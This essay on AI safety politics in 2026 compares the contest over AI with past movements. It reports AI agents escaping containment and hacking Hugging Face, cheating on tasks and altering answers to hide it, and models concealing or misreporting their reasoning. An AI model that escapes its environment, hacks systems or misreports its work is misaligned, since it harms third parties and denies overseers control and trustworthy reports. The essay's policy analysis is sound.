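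Better software weakens any limit based on counting chips. Suppose a treaty allows at most 100,000 chips for one project, and a dangerous model needs 200,000. If new methods halve the requirement within a year, a developer can build the model legally. A commentator at METR, which tests AI systems, makes this point about efficiency in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and prefers a measure of the model itself. An AI treaty would therefore need frequent revision, whereas a count of missile silos means the same thing from year to year.

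### The China argument

Meyer observes that governments have often answered disarmament movements by replacing fear of nuclear war with fear of an armed enemy. Forsberg's freeze applied to both the United States and the Soviet Union for this reason, but Reagan still said it would expose the United States to "nuclear blackmail". Accelerationists likewise argue that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will catch up, and a government with no respect for individual freedom will control the world's most powerful technology.

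Even people who want restraint accept part of this argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said after the White House meeting in September that companies had to make sure "we can win (the AI race) and win safely". *People must remain in control of the future*, a post by OpenAI's leaders, describes the most capable systems as increasingly important to countries. The argument is strongest against a pause by the United States alone, but it has little force against audits or incident reports, which need not slow a company down much.

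In the early 1980s, American critics of the nuclear freeze said that the Soviet Union was ahead in important weapons and that stopping would preserve its lead. The leading AI companies are American, so a mutual pause in AI development would instead preserve an American lead, and China would have the stronger reason to refuse. Safety advocates therefore need a Chinese government that fears losing control of AI more than it fears falling behind. American protesters can do little to bring that about, just as the freeze campaign could not choose the Soviet leader. But Gorbachev's rise shows that a rival government can change its position faster than most people expect.

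So far, American voters seem less persuaded by fear of China than they were by fear of the Soviet Union. In the Change Research poll of April 2026, most respondents chose stricter rules even at the risk of falling behind. Support in polls may not decide elections, though. Reagan won re-election in 1984 despite support for the freeze in polls.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, announced voluntary commitments. Each company promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to prevent them from hacking into systems. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into other companies' systems. Each company also agreed to hire independent auditors and to have a board committee review the results. In a September poll reported in The Straits Times'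 *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

The accord may well be mainly a way to calm that worry. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no means of enforcement in it, and Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said new technology had made earlier ideas for a law obsolete. Politicians who want to wait can now point to the accord, much as senators in 1982 could point to the Jackson–Warner resolution. Trump also used the occasion to promote more data centres, five weeks before an election in which they were unpopular. Alex Pascal, who directs a technology research centre at Harvard, told NPR that only legal liability,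 regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the danger.

One reason to think the restraint is real is that the companies accepted deadlines in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January. Safety advocates had asked for outside audits for years. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called the agreement a start, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it legally binding. Voluntary promises on AI have become law before, as when California's SB 53 required companies to publish safety plans, which several had already done voluntarily.

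But the auditors have no deadline, and the companies have not promised to hold back a model that fails. Safety advocates wanted compulsory audits before release. For now the accord is much closer to Reagan's change of tone in 1982 than to the INF Treaty.

It had not visibly demobilised anyone by November, when candidates who favoured regulation did well, though most voters had probably heard little about it. Meyer points out that states and cities have no control over nuclear weapons, so the freeze campaign's local victories bound nobody, and Reagan could settle the matter from Washington. State AI laws do bind companies, so a movement that wins little from the president can still turn to legislatures in states such as California and New York, unless Congress preempts their laws. An accord combined with preemption would be the closest equivalent to what happened in 1983 and 1984, because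 it would offer reassurance and also stop the movement from winning regulation through the states.

### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI's proposal goes further than the accord, because it would in principle stop development at certain points. On 30 November 2026 its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

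A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is four, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Laboratories could agree not to go below a certain loss until they could reliably monitor what their models were doing.

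Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he doubted that loss alone could serve as a limit. Companies measure loss before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do. A limit on loss alone would leave companies free to make their models more capable at that later stage. The 1963 test ban had the same weakness, because it limited one kind of testing and the superpowers did more of another.

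Sceptics see nothing in the proposal that would bind anyone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on OpenAI's post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. If politicians believed that the laboratories would restrain themselves, Leading the Future, which Brockman helps to fund, would have less to fear from politicians.

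OpenAI has nevertheless made some real sacrifices. By its own account, which Constantin reports, it paused work on its strongest models in September because an agent had broken out of a closed training environment, and the pause put it at a disadvantage. Competitors can also use its published loss figures to judge how far it has got. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a frequent critic of the company, thanked it for publishing them. A company that only wanted good publicity could have published something less revealing. But a successful concession would also win gratitude from critics, so Kokotajlo's thanks do not settle the question.

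The two camps in the AI debate overlap in a way they did not in the 1980s. No one in the Reagan administration funded the freeze campaign, whereas Anthropic helps fund the safety movement, signed the accord and has offered to work on shared measures with its rivals. If safety advocates come to rely on such cooperation, they may hesitate to attack the companies when it stalls. Yet because the companies do the training, they can also grant much of the movement's demand themselves. OpenAI says it wants shared rules so that careful laboratories do not fall behind, the same reason Forsberg gave for making the freeze mutual.

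An offer made for tactical reasons can still lead to a real limit. In 1981, under pressure from protests in Europe, Reagan offered to cancel NATO's new missiles there if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Several of his advisers liked the offer because they expected Moscow to refuse, and for years it did. Gorbachev eventually accepted nearly the same terms, and inspectors from each country then watched the other destroy its missiles. OpenAI's closest rival has partly answered its proposal, but nobody has yet specified a numerical limit or who would inspect compliance.

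## Features of the AI contest that none of the four cases had

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly discussing limits on AI while some of their employees wanted them to stop training stronger models. Nothing comparable happened at Philip Morris or in the Reagan administration. The AI contest is also unusual because the technology changes within months, each side fears an irreversible defeat, and an AI system could itself cause the event that transforms the contest. All of these differences have partial precedents, and some make a long stalemate less likely.

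### Safety advocates inside the companies

The AI safety movement gets money and expertise from the industry it wants to restrain, and Anthropic is a major source of both. In July 2026, Baeza Garcia reported that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had personally given $1 million to a super PAC that advocates AI regulation. Two months later, according to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

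Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, argued that AI industry insiders make the safety movement harder to dismiss as fringe, since they understand the technology best and have the most to lose from heavy regulation. But the public can't easily tell whether their warnings are sincere or self-serving. Global News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what the companies had to gain.

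An employee who resigns over safety is easier to believe because resigning means giving up a job. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

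Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger kept his job. So two people can agree about the danger but disagree about whether to work for the company that creates it.

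Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned and joined the independent evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) blames competition for pushing every leading company to spend too little on safety. He thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. In October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged other safety-minded employees to leave. Bengio (2026) admitted that he had played down the risks for years, believing what he needed to believe to continue work he loved.

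If the most worried employees follow Bengio's advice and leave, less worried people will make the decisions, and the movement will know less about models that the public has never seen. Much of the dispute is now about those models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described models that were hard or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources were anonymous and may not represent most employees. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

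The scientists who built the atomic bomb are a partial precedent. In July 1945, 70 scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed Leo Szilard's petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. After the war, scientists from the project successfully lobbied Congress for civilian control of atomic energy. But the government owned the bomb, and most of the scientists could return to universities. AI researchers often own shares in the companies they criticise, and those companies help pay for the campaign to regulate them.

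The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Many scientists had joined mainly because they feared a German bomb, yet nearly all of Rotblat's colleagues stayed. Safety advocates should therefore be careful about assuming that AI researchers would stop if the threat from competitors disappeared, because people who join a project because of a race may find other reasons to finish it.

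The tobacco company Brown & Williamson fired its head of research, Jeffrey Wigand, in 1993, and he later said on national television that it had manipulated the effects of nicotine. Wigand mattered because he contradicted what tobacco executives had told Congress. Coxon's resignation exposed less because he mostly confirmed what AI executives had already said. Still, two days after he resigned, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI, and ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) links their action partly to his departure.

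Safety advocates inside the companies make an early agreement on audits and disclosure more likely. A company that already tests its models loses little if a law requires its competitors to do the same. A pause, however, would threaten the income that pays these advocates and, in Anthropic's case, funds much of the movement's electoral campaign. The conflict could therefore end for people who want better safeguards but continue for those who want the companies to stop. Without industry money, the second group might be too small and poor to sustain a stalemate.

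### A technology that changes within months

Technology also changed the abortion conflict, but slowly. *Roe* allowed states to ban most abortions once a fetus could survive outside the womb, which doctors in 1973 usually put at about 28 weeks of pregnancy. By the time of *Casey* in 1992, better care for premature babies had moved that point, and the legal limit with it, to 23 or 24 weeks. The change took nineteen years, so both movements had plenty of time to adapt.

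AI has made demands and laws outdated much faster. The 2023 pause letter set its limit at GPT-4, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in April 2025 because it had better models. By then, a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have meant withdrawing products that millions of people used every day, a far larger demand than the letter's.

President Biden's executive order required developers to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump rescinded the order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched one of OpenAI's best models on several tests of mathematics and coding. Based on DeepSeek's published figures, the main stage of training can be estimated at about 3% of the reporting threshold. California still used the same threshold in SB 53 eight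 months later, but its legislators expected the definition to become outdated and told a state department to recommend updates every year.

Mathematics shows how quickly AI is advancing. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, was one of the most famous problems in mathematics and had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The two results came sixteen months apart, about as long as a state legislature can take to pass a difficult bill and put it into force.

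The proof also points to a gap in one of the movement's most popular demands, that developers test models before releasing them. Anthropic had not released its strongest model, so such a rule would not have applied to it. Mills found that employees at both companies were discussing whether to keep future models permanently for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A law that covered only public releases could give companies a reason to use their most dangerous models in private.

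Lawmakers can avoid some of this problem by regulating conduct instead of capability levels. A duty to report serious accidents, for instance, means much the same thing whether a model matches GPT-4 or can prove the Riemann hypothesis. Such a duty lasts longer than a numerical limit, but it restrains development less.

Deadlock in Congress protected existing environmental laws, but deadlock over AI mainly protects companies that want to keep training and selling models, and their position strengthens over time. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne warn of "points of no return", because people who have built AI into their work and public institutions will find it harder to resist further development. For example, a hospital that has replaced its scheduling staff with AI agents would have to hire and train people before it could obey a ban.

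Accelerationists can thus win much of what they want by preventing agreement, which makes an evenly balanced stalemate over AI unlikely to last ten years. But fast progress also frightens people who would otherwise ignore the subject, and it might bring supporters to the safety camp sooner than slow progress would. Deadlock would also favour accelerationists less if scientific obstacles stopped AI from improving, because legislators would have time to catch up. The results of 2025 and 2026 show little sign of such obstacles.

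### Losses that might be permanent

Some safety advocates think a single defeat would be final. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that if anyone builds AI smarter than people, everyone will die. Arc reports that Yudkowsky puts the odds at 99.5% and Soares above 95%, and that both want an indefinite worldwide ban on the most advanced research. Accelerationists fear permanent losses too, such as patients dying before a cure arrives or a decisive Chinese lead. Days after the White House accord, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had refused to cooperate despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

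The nuclear freeze is a close precedent for this part of the dispute, since its supporters feared a war that could end civilisation and its opponents feared Soviet domination. But a missile could stay in its silo for forty years without harming anyone, so a failure to agree did not by itself lead to war. People who share Yudkowsky's view think building the AI system is enough to cause the disaster, even if no government intends harm.

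It is hard to say who is right about the odds. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways humanity might survive. Science might fail to produce extremely powerful AI, or humanity might ban it. If neither happens, the systems might have goals that do not lead them to destroy people, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if none of the four happens, so the risk is the product of the chances that each does not happen, given that the earlier ones did not. If each of those chances is 50%, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If each is 90%, the risk is about 66%, and if each is 10%, it is one in ten thousand.

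Reasonable people could hold any of these views, and the results differ by a factor of more than 6,000. The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that humanity might also survive in ways the list leaves out, such as safe AI systems restraining dangerous ones. Cappelen and colleagues accepted that their method therefore gives an upper limit, but doubted that the limit was far too high. Better arguments may narrow the range, but probably not soon enough to settle the political dispute.

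Fear of permanent loss will probably harden the conflict while the outcome is still open. Opponents of abortion could accept defeat in 1992 and prepare for the next case. Someone who expects extinction within a few years has less reason to be patient, and may see an ally who accepts a modest law as a traitor. The same belief can also lead to despair. If safety advocates decided that companies had already built something nobody could control, many would stop campaigning, which would end the contest even if they were wrong.

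A government that pauses AI development can end the pause the next year. People may have died because of the delay, but society can still decide whether to proceed. It would lose that choice if it built an AI system that people could not shut down. This is a good reason to prefer a temporary pause when the risks are otherwise uncertain. An accelerationist can reply that a pause by one country does not preserve the choice if a rival continues, but this objection does not apply to a pause that both countries observe.

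Safety advocates can never win permanently. Cappelen and colleagues point out that a ban would have to hold for thousands of years, while every government and company kept an incentive to break it. Each new generation of researchers could reopen the question. Accelerationists might need to win only once, if the systems they built became impossible to remove. Even a very successful safety movement would therefore look like a stalemate, with a ban in place and opponents working to repeal it. If the conflict ends quickly, it is more likely that accelerationists have won.

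### When AI causes the critical event

Disasters have changed earlier conflicts, sometimes in ways that neither side expected. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska. A bill to open the Arctic refuge to drilling, which had just passed a Senate committee, stalled. Congress then passed an oil spill law with no votes against the final version. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people. This hurt the nuclear freeze because it made an agreement with Moscow harder to defend.

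The first widely discussed AI event of this kind came in July 2026, when agents from OpenAI escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Benton writes that hundreds of agents took part. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that September, he said that agents had broken out to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. He added that a person who did the same would have committed crimes.

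At the time of the first official response, the White House was only monitoring the incident, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026). Seven weeks later, in the week Coxon resigned, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models. Senator Bernie Sanders also announced a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had written safety rules.

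At the end of September, Basu described the voluntary accord as Washington's response to the series of safety failures. The same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems. In October, about 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international regulator and for companies to make such breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Within three months, the incident had made AI safety a higher priority in both parties, but it had not produced a federal law. ABC News noted that even narrow attempts to regulate technology companies had repeatedly failed in Congress.

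Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if an AI system clearly caused it and if developers could not easily have prevented it by adjusting the system. The Hugging Face breach clearly met the second condition. It may not have met the other two, because it killed nobody and OpenAI could publish a report on how it was improving its security. Size is a particular problem for anyone who hopes an accident will end the contest, because small accidents are common but change little, while very large ones are rare and may leave nobody able to respond.

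Cappelen and colleagues' historical examples are also less encouraging than they seem. The *Hindenburg* fire of 1937 helped end airship travel, but aeroplanes were about to replace airships anyway. They say that nobody has built an American nuclear plant from scratch since the accident at Three Mile Island. The accident was only one of several causes, though, and a company in Georgia completed two new reactors at an existing plant in 2023 and 2024. Cars kill more than a million people a year, yet there is no serious movement to ban them. People give up a dangerous technology more readily when they have a replacement, and AI has no obvious one.

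AI incidents will therefore most likely prolong the conflict. Safety advocates can organise around each breach, as gun control groups do after mass shootings, while accelerationists can cite each technical repair as evidence that the system works. A large accident that most people survived could end the stalemate in favour of restriction. If a hostile government caused it, however, Americans might want stronger AI for their own defence, which could end the stalemate in favour of acceleration.

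Cappelen and colleagues question whether safety advocates should always want to prevent accidents. They ask readers to imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nobody is hurt, further research isn't banned. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned the research in time. They conclude that the safety movement should put more effort into "accident leveraging", or using an accident or near-accident to win a ban on dangerous research.

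In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred object that it is probably wrong to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come or may turn out to be unnecessary. They also doubt the strategy would work. Companies could call a small accident a technical fault, and a nearly fatal one might come too late. The most dangerous systems might give no warning if they only pretended to be safe. This worry is no longer only theoretical, since Mills's sources said some advanced models already hid their reasoning or gave false accounts of it.

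Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about lost jobs. They think rapid automation could unite workers in many countries behind a ban, while a slow change would give governments time to calm people with small concessions. They conclude that safety advocates might have to support accelerationist policies for a while. They admit the plan could be self-defeating if the public found out about it. Mass unemployment could also help an authoritarian government take power.

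Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never proposed causing accidents or letting them happen, only preparing to act when one occurs. They know of no technology that workers' protests have permanently banned, though New Jersey has barred drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949. Unemployed Americans would have little influence on Chinese policy. And the faster companies adopt AI, the harder it becomes to remove. This last point seems to be a decisive argument against deliberately speeding up automation, because doing so would strengthen the industry before anyone knew whether protests would follow.

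The practical disagreement over accidents is smaller than the thought experiment suggests. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that a movement that had done nothing to prevent a disaster would have little credibility when it asked for new laws afterwards. The disagreement matters more when safety advocates choose which kind of law to support. Licences are meant to stop a dangerous model before anyone uses it, while liability makes a company pay after the harm. Cappelen and colleagues think that believers in accident leveraging have some reason to prefer liability, but no court could collect damages after the catastrophe that safety advocates fear most. Advocates could instead ask for licences now and have a stricter bill ready in case of an accident. Sanders did not announce a bill until September 2026, seven weeks after the Hugging Face breach became public, and by then OpenAI had already explained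 what it was doing to prevent another breach.

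## How much four past cases can predict

Even if AI closely resembled abortion, Wise Use, tobacco or the nuclear freeze, the resemblance would not justify much confidence about the future. Four conflicts are weak evidence of how such conflicts usually go, and people remember these four partly because they were unusually large. Someone who uses them to predict a long stalemate over AI has to defend three premises:

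1. The earlier conflicts shared certain conditions, such as broad stakes, several venues and losses that looked reversible.
2. Those conditions made the conflicts last.
3. The AI contest has the same conditions.

The earlier conflicts had less in common than this argument requires. The freeze campaign lasted only about seven years, and the tobacco companies eventually lost. Comparing a long conflict with a short one could show why one lasted longer if they differed in only a few ways, but these conflicts differ in too many. The freeze campaign faced a president who made concessions, had to win in Washington, and made a demand that a rival country would also have to accept. Any of these might explain why it faded. Even if each of the seven questions in the checklist for lasting conflict had only two possible answers, there would be 128 combinations, of which four cases can illustrate at most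 four.

### The conflicts people forget

Famous cases give an exaggerated idea of how long conflicts usually last, because a conflict that lasts for decades has more time to become prominent. Researchers still have good reasons to study them. Harris (2019), in *Social Movement Lessons From the US Anti-Abortion Movement*, looked for lessons for farmed animal advocates. He chose the United States partly because abortion had been more prominent there than elsewhere, so the movements were probably larger and left more to study.

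Suppose 50 new disputes involve broad values such as freedom or family, and ten last a decade while the other 40 fade sooner. If historians write only about the ten, their readers will find broad values in every case and may wrongly conclude that such disputes usually last.

Some disputes over technology did end fairly quickly. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Two years later the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of this work at Harvard and MIT. The city let it resume under local rules in 1977, Congress passed no law, and the controversy died down. Companies that made or used CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, formed a lobby in 1980 to resist regulation. But DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986, and governments agreed on a treaty the next year.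 Both disputes are at least as similar to the one over AI as the abortion dispute is.

All four main cases are also American. Davison's *Beyond Roe* recommends comparing American abortion politics with those of Poland and Argentina. In late 2020, Poland's constitutional court banned nearly all abortions, and Argentina's Congress legalised abortion about ten weeks later. Similar disagreements about values can therefore have opposite results under different institutions. AI policy will depend partly on the Chinese government and the European Union, and the history of American movements is a poor guide to what either will do.

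### Whether the conditions caused the outcomes

Meyer and Staggenborg drew their theory partly from the abortion conflict, so its success in explaining that conflict is not an independent test. *Opposing movement strategies in U.S. abortion politics* and Staggenborg's 2024 article both apply it to abortion again. When Laschever and Meyer studied the conflict over guns, they had to revise the idea that opposing movements grow and decline together.

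Kolb points out in *Protest and Opportunity* that researchers developed the main theories of social movements to explain how movements arise, not what they achieve. Even on how movements arise, the evidence about political opportunity conflicts. *Opportunity for Whom?* (Ramos, 2008) contrasts Doug McAdam's work on civil rights, which found that Black Americans mobilised as the political system opened to them, with Donatella della Porta's finding that Italian activists became more radical as their opportunities closed. If the AI safety movement grew, one could credit the opening if Congress had passed a safety law or the threat if Congress had blocked state safety laws, so the theory can't be used to predict growth in either case.

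The abortion conflict may also have causes that the theory leaves out. Gene Burns argues that reforms of abortion and contraception law face a "moral veto" unless reformers present the issue in terms moderate citizens can accept. If he is right, a different argument for the same laws might have met less resistance, even with the same courts, parties and money.

### Choosing a favourable precedent

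Each camp can find a past conflict that supports it because there are so many to choose from. Andreessen chose nuclear power, which he says fearful people stifled. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, told Transformer that the campaign against slavery should give activists hope because it changed public opinion quickly. But after campaigners formed their committee in 1787, Parliament took twenty years to ban the slave trade and decades more to end slavery.

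A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a post about past restrictions on technology, warns that people can easily learn the wrong lessons from nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The commenter thinks AI is more like the railways, and that policymakers would treat it like CFCs only if scientists clearly agreed that it threatened human existence. Whether someone expects rapid construction or a treaty therefore depends on whether they compare AI to railways or to CFCs.

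Later events can also change the lesson of a case. When Harris began his study, he believed that the anti-abortion movement had mostly failed and that its tactics were therefore ones to avoid. The Supreme Court overturned *Roe* less than three years after he published. By 2026, Littlefield was urging abortion-rights activists to copy their opponents, who had been "methodical and radical at the same time" (*What the Pro-Choice Movement Can Learn From Those Who Overturned "Roe"*). Harris had noted that new justices might reverse *Roe*. He also concluded that a close alliance with one party might bring faster progress at first and stagnation later, but the movement gained its majority on the Court through its alliance with Republicans.

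### Whether to build a mass movement

These problems matter because people use past movements to decide what AI safety advocates should do next. In his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht argued that a mass movement needs a simple, constant demand, whereas useful AI rules keep changing with the technology. His example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. It united people with very different motives behind one demand but could not move them to another issue, as the UK Independence Party's weak results after the referendum showed. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether fewer people die, but AI safety campaigners have no visible measure of whether the risk of extinction is falling. Leicht expects that more popular causes, such as jobs or hostility to technology companies, would take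 over the movement.

The British example supports Leicht's argument less than it first seems to. Nigel Farage, UKIP's former leader, later led a new party, Reform UK, which won 14% of the vote in 2024 with a campaign mainly about immigration. The American anti-abortion movement also changed its demands several times. Movements can apparently change their demands if a shared purpose connects the old ones to the new. Leicht's argument works better against technical demands, such as a limit on computing power.

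Leicht also worries about whether public opposition looks genuine. He thinks senators rejected the ban on state AI laws in July 2025 partly because the opposition to it did, and that they might have dismissed it if safety donors had organised it. Advocates have since done more to shape public opinion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a campaign to convince people that superintelligent AI could end civilisation, which included paid content on social media. Accelerationists complained of a paid influence campaign, but candidates who favoured regulation still did well in November. This is only weak evidence against Leicht, because much of the voters' anger was about data centres and safety donors had little to do with it.

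Leicht also fears that extremists will discredit everyone else. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. According to Transformer, police arrested a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Polls that September still showed wide concern about AI safety, so the attack does not seem to have done lasting damage. Radical groups sometimes help moderate ones. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, cites Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The protests were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation, and moderate groups then won policy changes. Leicht accepts that this can happen when the public can tell the groups apart. He doubts that the public could do so in AI safety, where the same donors may fund both.

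In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, Social Change Lab argues for a mass movement and lists five ingredients: a shared grievance, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunity. The article points to Greta Thunberg, whose solitary protest outside the Swedish parliament in 2018 grew into school strikes around the world. But many people have protested alone without attracting followers, and some may have had the same ingredients. Without studying those failures, nobody can tell whether the ingredients distinguish movements that grow from those that don't. A movement that grows may also fail to change policy, as the freeze campaign's defeat in the Senate showed.

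An experiment by Social Change Lab supports part of Leicht's argument. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that in March 2026 the group had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. Human extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. A mass movement would therefore probably form around something else, as Leicht expects. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, accepts this. He told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and that safety advocates need such allies to have any influence on the law. Leicht would prefer separate groups that each speak for one constituency, such as artists or young people. They disagree mostly about whether allies who care about jobs would still support rules against extinction when legislators started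 to bargain, and the four cases don't show which of them is right.

Sentience Institute's *Key Lessons From Social Movement History* compares five case studies. It advises people who want to protect future sentient beings, such as conscious AI, to build a credible professional movement first and try broader tactics when good opportunities arise. AI safety has developed in roughly that order, though five cases are hardly a better basis for prediction than four. Faunalytics' *Tactics From Social Movements* describes the tactics of nearly 100 movements, but describing tactics doesn't show whether they worked, and the report notes that little research has evaluated specific tactics.

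### What Roe implies about backlash

Harris also concluded from the abortion conflict that legal change without popular support can give opponents momentum. Activism against abortion surged after *Roe*, but the ruling's effect on public opinion is less clear. Charles Franklin and Liane Kosaki compared surveys from 1972 and 1973. Among people who had heard of the ruling, Catholics and nonwhite respondents had become more opposed to abortion on request, while the 168 people who had not heard of it answered much as respondents had in 1972. Another analysis of the same surveys found that the ruling made almost every group more permissive.

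Harris admits that the wording of *Roe*, rather than its lack of support, may have provoked the backlash. He also found that state legislation had mobilised opponents of abortion, so the problem was not limited to courts. The riskiest step is generalising from one famous ruling to unpopular legal changes, and Harris himself says that a single case is not strong evidence for any particular claim. If his warning applies to AI, accelerationists have more reason to heed it than safety advocates. Large majorities in both parties support safety tests, whereas a federal law that cancelled state protections could give the safety movement the kind of grievance that *Roe* gave its opponents.

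### Predictions that could fail

AI safety advocates get little feedback on their strategies because, as *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* observes, some of the harms they fear may appear only in the future. Past conflicts can help if people use them to make predictions that could be proved wrong sooner. Nobody can confirm a durable stalemate over AI before 2033, but the narrower predictions in the table could fail by the end of 2030. If a prediction's condition never occurs, the prediction is untested and should not count as a success.

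| If this happens | Prediction and measure | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Congress bars stricter state rules on AI safety without adopting comparable federal ones | In the next two-year election cycle, political committees that favour AI regulation at least double what they raise from donors who give $200 or less | These donations grow by less than that, or fall |
| AI companies publish the outside audits they have promised, and Congress passes no binding safety law | Total attendance at American protests about AI safety, by one independent count, is lower in the two years after the first audits than in the two years before | Attendance stays level or rises |
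| The main presidential candidates of 2028 take opposite sides on compulsory reviews of advanced models | By 2030 Democratic and Republican voters differ by at least 24 points on such reviews, averaged over two or more polls | The average gap is smaller |
| Five states stop new large data centres for at least a year | Within two years, a group with 10,000 dues-paying members opposes the restrictions and gets less than half its income from AI and data centre companies | No such group exists |

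The prediction about small donations is useful because two of the earlier cases suggest opposite answers. After *Roe* and again after *Dobbs*, the losing side mobilised, but in tobacco control, preemption may have deprived the movement of places to organise. Donations may also rise for other reasons. *AI populism's warning shots* reported in April 2026 that AI was gaining importance among voters faster than any other issue, so a fair test should check whether donations grew faster after the law than before it.

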